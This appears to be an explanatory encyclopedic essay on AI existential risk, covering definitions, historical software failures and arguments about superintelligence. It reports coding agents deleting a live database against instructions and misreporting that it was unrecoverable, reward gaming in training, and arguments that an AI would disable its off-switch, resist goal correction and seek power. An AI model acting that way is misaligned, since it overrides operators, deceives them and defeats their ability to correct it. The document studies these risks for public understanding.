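# Does AI pose an existential risk, or only a risk of serious harm?

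## What makes a catastrophe existential?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and asteroid impacts are the usual candidates, and philosophers and computer scientists have argued for more than two decades over whether artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential risk too. Hardly anyone disputes that faulty AI systems do harm, but people disagree about whether they could do harm from which humanity would never recover.

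An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) contrasts it with a system that answers a question and stops. An AI is misaligned when it pursues aims that differ from those its makers or users intended. It is badly programmed, in the broad sense, when its code, objective or training makes it do something its makers did not intend. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. None of these terms implies that the machine is conscious or hostile.

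### Scope and intensity

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be personal, local or global. Intensity is how badly the outcome would affect the group's members. An endurable outcome may cause great destruction, but people can recover from it or find ways to cope. A terminal outcome either kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so that they can no longer live anything like the life they hoped for.

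The result is a grid of six cells. At the personal scale, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal car crash is terminal. At the local scale, a recession in one country is endurable and genocide is terminal. At the global scale, Bostrom's example of an endurable risk is the thinning of the ozone layer. Existential risks fall in the remaining cell, global and terminal, which he marks with an X. He defines them as risks whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

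Bostrom calls even a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover from either. He adds that neither would be acceptable, and that both would be terminal for many individuals and persecuted groups.

Probability is a third dimension, by which Bostrom means the best estimate people can make from the evidence they have at the time. Before the first atomic explosion, in 1945, some people worried that it might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first human-made existential risk because the people who ran it had some reason for doubt. Likewise, the claim that AI poses an existential risk is about present evidence, and a good outcome fifty years from now would not by itself prove it wrong.

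The grid handled ageing badly. Ageing kills everyone now alive, so it looks both global and terminal, yet humanity carries on. According to *A New Typology of Risks*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom later enlarged the grid to separate the members of a lineage from the lineage itself. The new version, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013), extends scope beyond "global" to risks that affect humanity for many generations and then to "pan-generational" risks, which affect all or almost all generations to come. It also replaces "terminal" with "crushing", and defines an existential risk as one that is at least crushing in severity and pan-generational in scope.

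### Extinction and the other endings

Both grids allow for existential catastrophes that people survive. In 2002 Bostrom divided the possibilities into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, and in 2013 he replaced these with four classes with plainer names. He defined the earlier classes in terms of posthumanity, a society of beings whose minds, bodies and lifespans technology has greatly enhanced, and the later ones in terms of technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that is feasible.

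| 2002 category | Meaning | Nearest 2013 class | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate | Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity | Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity |
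| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but only in a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable | Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value | Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later events ruin them for good |

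The rows match only roughly. In 2002, the main example of a "whimper" was a slow evolutionary competition that eliminates things people value but that give no competitive advantage. In 2013, this kind of competition falls under "flawed realisation", as a case where a civilisation starts well but in a way it cannot sustain.

Bostrom's 2002 lists include a badly programmed superintelligence twice. It is fourth among the bangs, which he ranks tentatively by likelihood. In this scenario, the makers mistakenly give the machine goals that lead it to annihilate humankind, for instance by making a subgoal its supreme goal. In one example, they ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked the question. The superintelligence also appears among the shrieks, where it takes over and implements the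 faulty goals it was given, but the result is a posthuman world that contains very little of what it might have contained.

The repetition is deliberate, as the word "again" in the second entry shows. Bostrom sorts disasters by how they end, and bad programming is a cause that can lead to either ending, depending on what the faulty goal leaves intact. A footnote adds the case of a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely. Bostrom would also call this a shriek, unless the machine were too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself.

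A superintelligence could also cause an existential catastrophe without malfunctioning or being badly programmed. In another of the shrieks, a small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. The machine does what the group wants, and the resulting world may reflect only that group's peculiar values.

Extinction and stagnation are matters of fact, at least once they have happened, but calling a future "flawed" requires a judgment about value. Bostrom uses "irremediably" to mean that nobody could feasibly correct the flaw afterwards, and "dismally" to mean that only a small part of the attainable value is realized. He accepts that this makes the concept of existential risk partly evaluative. His definitions leave open exactly what has to be lost, and how much of it.

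### What has to be lost

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves compares four kinds of answer: extinction, loss of actual value, loss of expected value and loss of potential.

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so the definition has to specify premature extinction. It also has to exclude people slowly evolving into a different species, which would not in itself be cause for concern. Greaves therefore reads "humanity" as intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth, though whether that includes enhanced people or AI successors is disputed. She finds even this definition too narrow, because it omits a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level ever after, and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control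 the whole world permanently. Some people also doubt that premature extinction would be very bad, because of their views about the value of future lives or about what humans do to other animals. They could still fear permanent tyranny and want a term that covers it.

A broader definition is based on the loss of actual value. It counts an event as an existential catastrophe if the event actually causes humanity to lose a large fraction of the value of its future. Nobody could apply this test with confidence at the time, since a regime that looks permanent may fall in ten years. The definition also includes some very innocent events. Suppose somebody helps a stranger across the road, this changes who is born later through a chain of accidents, and one of those people founds a permanent world dictatorship a century on. Helping the stranger would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds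 this a little strange but not fatal to the definition, because it would give nobody a reason to stop helping strangers.

Most of the literature defines an existential catastrophe in terms of humanity's potential. Bostrom does, and so does the philosopher Toby Ord, whose definition, quoted by Greaves, is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". But potential is hard to define. It could mean the value of the best future that remains possible. Greaves tests this reading on a worldwide dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, with about a 1% chance that somebody overthrows it. The best future is still possible, so on this reading the dictatorship has destroyed no potential, which cannot be right. Potential could also mean the value humanity could expect if it followed the best course available. This reading fails too, because in many of the feared scenarios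 the danger is that people would not follow the best course.

The dictatorship makes good futures much less likely and bad ones much more likely. Expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probability, measures this change directly. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly spelled out, amounts to expected value.

Her test can be written with three quantities. Let E be the expected value of the future as the evidence now stands, E(C) the expected value if some event C occurred, and E(X) the expected value if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

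E − E(C) > α × [E − E(X)]

The left side is the value lost because of the event. The bracket on the right is the value that would be lost through immediate extinction, and α (alpha) is the fraction of that loss which an event must exceed to count as existential. Greaves suggests that α might be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. She leaves the threshold vague because the ordinary concept is vague about it too. The comparison is with extinction because this isolates the value that depends on humanity's survival. The pleasures of an undiscovered alien civilisation, for example, would exist in either case, so they cancel out.

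The phrase "if some event C occurred" can mislead, because an event can lower our estimate of the future without making the future worse. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that has made itself permanent with the help of powerful AI. Only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else still hopes for a successful revolt. When the public finds out, their estimate of the future collapses, although the takeover, not the discovery, caused the loss. If we simply updated on the news, the discovery itself would count as a catastrophe. Greaves therefore prefers counterfactual imaging, which works out what the event would bring about and ignores what it would reveal about things already settled. By the same reasoning, a laboratory test that exposes a dangerous AI system is bad news but not a catastrophe.

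Greaves adds one more condition, that the loss be permanent. Without it, the test would include a case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of them in torment. They then die without descendants, and life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as great as that from extinction. Greaves excludes such a case because the dangers people actually worry about would make the whole future worse, not because it would be any less terrible.

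### An invented example

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the future now has an expected value of 100, immediate extinction would reduce this to 0, and α is 50%. An event is then existential only if it reduces expected value by more than 50. Suppose also that a full recovery restores the value to 100 and that a future without recovery is worth 0.

| Event | Deaths | Expected value afterwards | Loss | Existential? |
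|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI failure kills ten million people, and society repairs the damage | 10 million | 99 | 1 | No |
| A disaster kills 99% of people, with a 90% chance of recovery | About 8 billion | 90 | 10 | No |
| An AI system takes control of the world without bloodshed, leaving a 5% chance of recovery | None | 5 | 95 | Yes |

The only existential catastrophe in the table is the event in which nobody dies. The disaster in the second row doesn't qualify because the calculation covers the whole future, and the survivors still have a good chance of reaching most of it. Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone relies on the same thought. The classification would be monstrous as a judgement of how bad the disaster is for those who live through it or die in it, but it doesn't measure that. The disaster would be existential if the chance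 of recovery were below 50%, or below 10% with α at 90%.

Whether the takeover is existential also depends on the assumption that life without recovery is worth nothing. If it is worth 20 instead, the expected value after the takeover is 24 (5% of 100 plus 95% of 20) and the loss is 76, which is existential with α at 50% but not at 90%. If people under the machine's rule lived well enough for that future to be worth 60, the loss would be 38 and the takeover would not be existential at either setting. So two people can agree on every fact about a takeover, including that nobody will ever reverse it, and still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe, because they value a future without human control differently.

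A permanent loss can also be too small to count as existential. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a world government that reduces the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. On the scale above, that loss is only 5.

### Recoverable and permanent

Harm is recoverable, however large, if humanity can later regain its former prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a recovery need not recreate today's institutions or technologies, and that a collapse lasting centuries may still be recoverable. Two disasters with similar death tolls can differ in whether humanity can recover if only one of them spares the knowledge and organisation that survivors need to rebuild.

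A claim that a catastrophe would be permanent therefore needs its own evidence, beyond evidence that it would be severe. Bostrom argued in 2013 that one might expect people to rebuild civilisation eventually even after a global nuclear war, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse must explain why they would not. He suggested some possible reasons: the disaster might destroy a resource that recovery depends on, the human gene pool might degenerate irreversibly, or tiny groups might possess ineradicable knowledge that lets them bring civilisation down. In 2002 he had also worried that the easily reached coal and oil would already be gone when people attempted a second industrial revolution, though he granted that surviving records of past technology would make rebuilding easier.

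Definitions differ on how certain it must be that humanity will not recover. In a passage from his book *The Precipice* (2020), quoted by the research group Convergence Analysis, Ord includes cases where "there remains some remote chance of recovery" and deliberately leaves the threshold vague. Greaves's expected-value definition also allows some chance of recovery, so the dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow counts as an existential catastrophe as soon as it takes power. Sienicki and Sienicki are stricter. For them, an existential catastrophe is something that actually happens to humanity, and a low estimate of the chance of recovery does not show that a collapse is irreversible. On their view, the bloodless takeover in the table has a 95% chance of proving to be an existential catastrophe, whereas on Greaves's it already is one. This difference matters much more for describing the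 event afterwards than for deciding beforehand how hard to try to prevent it, because both views start from the same 95%.

Convergence Analysis notes that humanity could lose its prospects slowly, or without anyone noticing. Ord compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child does not suffer immediately, but the damage to their later life may already be beyond repair. Writers on the subject use "lock-in" for a state of the world that nobody can change once it has come about.

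### Global catastrophes

A global catastrophe is an event that does serious damage worldwide, whether or not humanity can recover. Thresholds for serious damage vary. *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2009) reports that the book's editors, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, use a threshold of roughly ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars in damage. For AI, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths or severe disruption to the global social and political order as examples of catastrophic harm, and treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones.

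In the invented example, the AI failure that kills ten million people is a global catastrophe by either standard, but it leaves humanity's prospects almost intact. The bloodless takeover is harder to classify. It clearly disrupts the world's political order, but it might not show up at all in a count of deaths and financial losses, so anyone who looks for existential danger only in casualty figures could miss it.

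Whether a catastrophe is existential also affects how people can protect themselves. Bostrom observes that humanity learned to manage epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents like Chernobyl and Bhopal by trial and error. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that existential risks from AI call for prevention, because people cannot learn from a failure of that kind. After a recoverable disaster, even a very large one, engineers and governments can study what went wrong and change the next system.

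## How do badly programmed systems cause harm, and why has it stayed limited?

Faulty software has killed hospital patients and airline passengers, cost a trading firm more than $460 million in under an hour, and assigned false debts to hundreds of thousands of people. In each case, someone eventually found the fault and forced a change, and society kept functioning. Whether this record is reassuring about more powerful AI depends on why the harm stayed limited.

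### Four kinds of fault

A coding error makes a program do something its specification rules out. When a requirement is wrong, the program does what the engineers specified, but what they specified is dangerous, often because they overlooked or misjudged a situation. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) observed that most computer-related accidents had come from wrong requirements rather than coding errors. Tests that compare a program with its specification can expose coding errors but not wrong requirements.

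A proxy objective is a measurable stand-in for an aim that the makers cannot write down directly. It causes trouble when a system can meet the proxy without achieving the aim. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) calls it "proxy gaming" when an AI pursues a flawed objective to an extreme. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a harmless example in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it with the game's own score, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The boat never finished the race. It circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, and scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

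A program can learn the wrong goal even when its objective is right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues trained a program on a game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end.

When developers train a system, they write the training code and choose the examples and the score. An automatic procedure then adjusts the system's internal numbers, called weights, until its average score across the training situations is high. Nobody wrote an instruction to circle in the lagoon or to run to the right. In the boat race, the score differed from what the developers wanted. In the coin game, the score matched what they wanted, but reaching the coin and running to the right both earned full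 marks in every training level. A high average score in training does not, by itself, determine what the system will do in other situations.

Fixing a trained model also differs from fixing hand-written code. An engineer who finds a coding error can correct the line that contains it. A large trained model may have billions of weights, and no single weight specifies its goal. Developers usually have to change the training examples or the score, train again, and check whether the new behaviour holds in situations outside the training set. The best-documented software disasters all involve hand-written code, which is easier to inspect than a trained model.

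### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was a radiation therapy machine that treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needs a beam current about 100 times stronger, because the equipment that shapes the X-rays absorbs much of the beam. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the machine fired at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous overdose.

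An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent radiation overdoses. On the Therac-25, AECL relied largely on software. Leveson and Turner recount that AECL left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis. The company put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the figure.

In March 1986 the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then moved the cursor back and corrected it. She was experienced and typed fast, so she finished the correction while the software was still setting the machine's magnets. That took about eight seconds, and the software checked for corrections only during the first part of that time. Her correction came after the check, so it moved the turntable but left the beam at its X-ray settings.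 The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the one she had requested, so she pressed the key to proceed, and it fired again. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, but later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. He died five months later. A second Tyler patient received an overdose in April and died within three weeks.

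The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, found the cause by working with the operator to repeat her keystrokes until they could produce the malfunction at will. AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce it until he explained how quickly they had to type. Weeks before the first Tyler accident, AECL had told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that its machine could not have injured a patient there and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although AECL already knew of a suspected overdose in Hamilton, Ontario.

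There were only eleven Therac-25 radiation therapy machines, and they gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The US Food and Drug Administration declared the machine defective in May 1986, but the sixth overdose happened before American and Canadian regulators advised against routine use in February 1987. AECL, the manufacturer, then added hardware safeguards. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed and tested the software is incomplete.

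A physicist in Chicago later found the same coding error in his Therac-20. The machine blew fuses whenever new students used it and edited their entries in unusual ways. Its protective circuits stopped the beam, so the error that had killed patients on the Therac-25 was only a nuisance.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the cause to a piece of old code.

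Knight had stopped using the code in 2003 but never deleted it. The code split large customer orders into smaller ones and counted the shares bought or sold, so that it would stop when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and did not retest the remaining code. In 2012 its programmers reused the old code's activation switch for a new feature. A technician then missed one of the firm's eight order-routing servers when installing the new software, and no one else checked the installation.

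When the market opened, the eighth server ran the old code, which no longer had anything to make it stop. It generated over four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before trading began, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The engineers then made matters worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those as well.

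Knight lost more than $460 million. The error also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so some people paid too much and others got a bargain. The SEC's order contains little about how anyone might undo those trades, but the market itself kept working. The next year, Knight merged with another company and agreed to a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013). The SEC also criticised Knight's response to a $7.5 million loss in 2011, when the firm fixed that specific problem but did not consider whether other systems might send erroneous orders.

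### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and the central fault was a wrong requirement. Boeing had fitted larger engines, which affected the aircraft's stability in some conditions, so it added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS would push the nose down when nothing was wrong.

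The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, concluded that this design had met all certification requirements. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond correctly in time. Federal guidelines allow four seconds for such a response. One of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found no evidence that the company had reported this result to regulators, airlines or pilots, though no rule required it to. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. One of the company's aims was to spare airlines the expense of simulator training.

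On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air jet gave readings that were wrong by about 21 degrees, and MCAS began to push the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, worked out what to do, and the crew cut power to the motor MCAS was using and landed safely. But the captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The next day another crew flew the same aircraft and struggled against more than 20 MCAS activations before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

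A coding fault also meant that an alert designed to warn pilots and mechanics when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. KNKT's nine contributing factors also include the sensor's faulty repair, the missing log entry and poor coordination between the pilots, so no single correction to the code would have dealt with them all.

After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false reading, killing 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the model, and the FAA followed on 13 March. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more.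 It also pushes the nose down only once per event, and never harder than the pilots can counteract.

### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, looked for welfare overpayments. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Robodebt would spread their A$26,000 annual income evenly, attributing A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the thirteen in which they earned nothing, and could produce a debt they did not owe. It used the average as a proxy for real income, which worked for people with steady wages but failed for people with irregular work, who were among those most likely to need benefits. Officials had removed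 most of the human checks, and recipients had to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

The people who received the letters noticed the fault first. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal, but it continued the practice until November 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court. In his 2021 judgment on a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)*, Justice Bernard Murphy wrote that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of about A$751 million.

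The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. These payments could not undo the worst harm. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts.

### AI agents and the strike on Minab

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with a coding agent made by Replit. He had told it to make no more changes. By his account, the agent then deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It also produced a message that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried and was able to restore it.

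Lemkin's instruction was only text in the model's input, so it could change which outputs were likely but could not block an action the way a missing password would. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. Like the locks on the Therac-20, this separation limits what the software can do whether or not it works as intended.

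In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon engineers had let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes to a cloud service the previous December. The agent deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon blamed human error, because staff had given the agent too much access, and noted that the outage affected one service in one region. Both accounts can be true, because an agent with permission to delete a system can cause an outage with one poor choice, and people decide what permissions it has.

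AI's role in a far worse event is still disputed. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and a strike on a school in the city of Minab killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (*Newsweek*, 2026) drew on press reports that cited American officials and blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The US military was using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir says no evidence shows its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (*Outlook India*, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November.

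Without those findings, nobody outside the investigation can say whether Minab, like the other cases, involved a badly programmed system. If the military's records still showed a building's former use, a program that worked correctly could have passed on the error. The pace of the strikes is weak evidence. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams can work at once, so we can't tell from the average how long anyone spent checking the school.

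### What kept the harm recoverable

The deaths in these disasters were irreversible, but humanity's prospects afterwards were much the same as before. The harm was therefore recoverable in the sense that matters for existential risk.

Harm has stayed limited partly because each fault had a narrow reach. A Therac-25 could injure only the patient on its table. MCAS flew on one family of aircraft, and Knight's order router normally handled about 1% of trading in listed American shares. Shared use weakens this protection. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure, their failures may become correlated. For example, if ten hospitals used ten unrelated systems that each failed on 1% of days, the chance of all ten failing on the same day would be one in a hundred billion billion (0.01¹⁰). If they all used one system with the same failure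 rate, and it failed everywhere at once, the chance would be one in a hundred. A shared system also lets its maker repair every copy at once, which AECL could not do, but only after somebody notices the fault, and a bad update would also reach every copy.

The damage was also visible, but this helped less than one might expect. Everyone could see that an aircraft had crashed. The burns on the first Yakima patient were just as visible, but the staff did not know what had caused them and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the marks. Robodebt's errors reached households in separate letters, and each looked like a private dispute. Hospital staff and welfare recipients needed to learn of other cases before they could see a pattern. Lemkin's data survived because he did not accept his agent's account of what had happened. As agents take over longer tasks, fewer people will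 watch each step, and some will rely on such accounts.

Harm stayed limited because institutions outside the failed system kept working. Hospitals had other machines, airlines had other aircraft, Knight's competitors kept trading, and an Australian court could rule against the government. This looks like the strongest of the protections in these cases, since no software fault so far has come close to disabling courts, hospitals and regulators together. It would weaken if those institutions came to depend on the same AI systems they were supposed to check or replace.

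Finally, it was people who resisted correction in these cases, not the software. AECL denied that its machine could cause an overdose, Boeing withheld what its test pilot had found, and Australian officials carried on after a tribunal had ruled against them. Once they gave way or were overruled, nothing in the systems themselves prevented correction. MCAS came closest to resisting, because it pushed the nose down again each time the pilots pulled it up, but it was only responding to a sensor, and two switches were enough to stop it. Greater autonomy could weaken this protection more than any of the others. An agent that plans how to reach a goal may do better at it if nobody switches it off, and a capable enough agent could try to prevent a shutdown.

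## Why might a mistake in a superintelligent machine be fatal?

In 2002, Bostrom gave the example of a machine that turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem. Its makers' mistake is ordinary. They wanted the answer as one useful thing among many, but they built a machine with no other goal. OpenAI's racing boat had a similar fault, but it only went round in circles. Bostrom's machine can annihilate humankind because he adds the condition, in half a sentence, that its intellectual advantage gives it enough power to do so. Much of the later literature is an attempt to show why that condition might hold and why people might be unable to correct the mistake.

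### The letter of the goal

Bostrom returned to the example in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and called the general problem perverse instantiation, in which a machine achieves its goal as written but defeats the purpose of the people who wrote it. A commentary on the book published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies works through one of his cases. Programmers give a machine the goal of making people smile, expecting it to use jokes, but it could achieve the goal more reliably by paralysing everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin. If the programmers rule out interfering with facial muscles, the machine can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to making people happy, it can put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Each repair closes only the loopholes the programmers have thought of, and they overlook others because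 they rely on unwritten assumptions they share with other people.

A machine can also do enormous damage with a goal that has no such loophole. Bostrom uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for cases where it builds far more machinery than the task seems to need. The solar-system calculator is an example. In the 2014 version, the problem is the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous unproved conjecture. Bostrom argues that asking for a limited amount of something would not be enough to prevent such cases.

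Suppose a machine scores 1 if it has made at least a million paperclips and 0 otherwise. After making a million, it might estimate a one-in-a-billion chance that it has miscounted. Making more paperclips, or building a bigger computer to check the count, could reduce this to one in a trillion. The gain is tiny, but nothing else affects the score, so the machine would still prefer to keep building. Programmers could instead let the machine stop once it is 95% confident. Bostrom replies that it might not reach 95% by a route people would find sensible. This reply is weaker than the others because he shows only that a disastrous route is possible, and gives no reason for the machine to prefer it. The IEET commentator was also unsure how seriously to take such remote possibilities.

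Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a nearly correct goal might not be good enough. He compares it to dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly, which does not connect the caller to somebody 90% similar to him. In his view, human values have many parts, and leaving out one could remove almost everything people care about from the future. For example, an alien species that shared every human value but was much less prone to boredom might spend most of its resources replaying a single wonderful experience.

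### Would a superintelligence know better?

A machine's goal is whatever its code and training gave it, even if it understands that its programmers meant something else. A machine able to dismantle the solar system would presumably understand that nobody wanted it to, and Bostrom agrees. But it might use its knowledge of the programmers' intentions only to avoid alarming them.

This answer relies on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) illustrates this with a program that tries to lose at chess. Making the program more intelligent makes it better at losing, but it does not start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, even after it has learned what people mean by "good" and "right".

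The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible in principle. Carlsmith notes that intelligence and certain goals could still be strongly correlated in practice. If the thesis is true, intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that a machine would be benevolent, but expecting it to have a bad goal requires a separate argument.

In 2002, Bostrom described the mistake as a human error in choosing the goal. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the subject, puts more weight on training. It distinguishes outer alignment, choosing the right goal, from inner alignment, getting the system to adopt any chosen goal at all. The racing boat had an outer problem, and the program in the coin game had an inner one. MIRI considers the inner problem more fundamental. It thinks developers are not even close to a "be careful what you wish for" catastrophe, because they can't yet give a superintelligence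 a goal it would carry out. On this view, the smile example is too optimistic because it assumes that the machine adopts the goal its makers wrote down.

### Why different goals lead to the same conflict

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as survival and resources. If this is right, it may be possible to say whether a future machine would be dangerous without knowing its goal. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot would, without special precautions, resist being turned off and try to acquire resources. Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 and listed five aims that would help with almost any goal: staying in existence, keeping the same goal, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

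Simple arithmetic shows why a machine might prevent its operators from switching it off. Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine has a 90% chance of completing its task if it keeps running and no chance if it is switched off, and that there is a 20% chance its operators will switch it off. Its overall chance of success is 72%. If it can disable the switch, and doing so lowers its chance of completing the task by only one percentage point, its overall chance rises to 89%. The calculation is the same whether the task is curing a disease or counting paperclips, and it does not require the machine to fear death.

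The result would change if the machine's goal gave enough weight to obeying its operators, if the machine could not reach the switch, or if its planning didn't account for the switch. Carlsmith therefore limits his argument to systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. Their models are also good enough to work out the consequences of gaining more power over people or preventing a shutdown. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, plans well but models only the game.

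A machine's aim of keeping the same goal matters most when developers try to correct it. If they replace a wrong goal, the machine will do worse at the goal it has now. MIRI concludes that a machine that becomes powerful before it has the right goal would try to prevent the correction. MIRI also gives three reasons why such a machine might go beyond defending itself and wipe people out. People use land, energy and matter that it could use for something else. They could also build a rival superintelligence with different goals. And even if people posed no threat to it, the waste and heat from its construction projects could make the Earth uninhabitable.

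Carlsmith thinks a machine that seeks power differs from other dangerous technology because it would work against the people trying to contain it, and it might be better at planning than they are. The harm from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown is passive. Contamination is difficult to clean up, but it doesn't actively resist the cleanup. Faulty systems that don't seek power can still do a great deal of harm, but only with the power they already have, and they won't fight to keep it. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see how such a fault could reach an existential scale before someone noticed and fixed it.

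This is also the most disputed step. The claim that most goals give an agent reason to take control from humanity is much stronger than the claim that they give it some reason to acquire some resources. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for existential risk needs the stronger claim and that none of the leading defences of that claim succeeds.

### An intelligence explosion

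A machine that seeks power is only a minor problem if it can't get much of it. The oldest argument that it could get a great deal comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one, and so on. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

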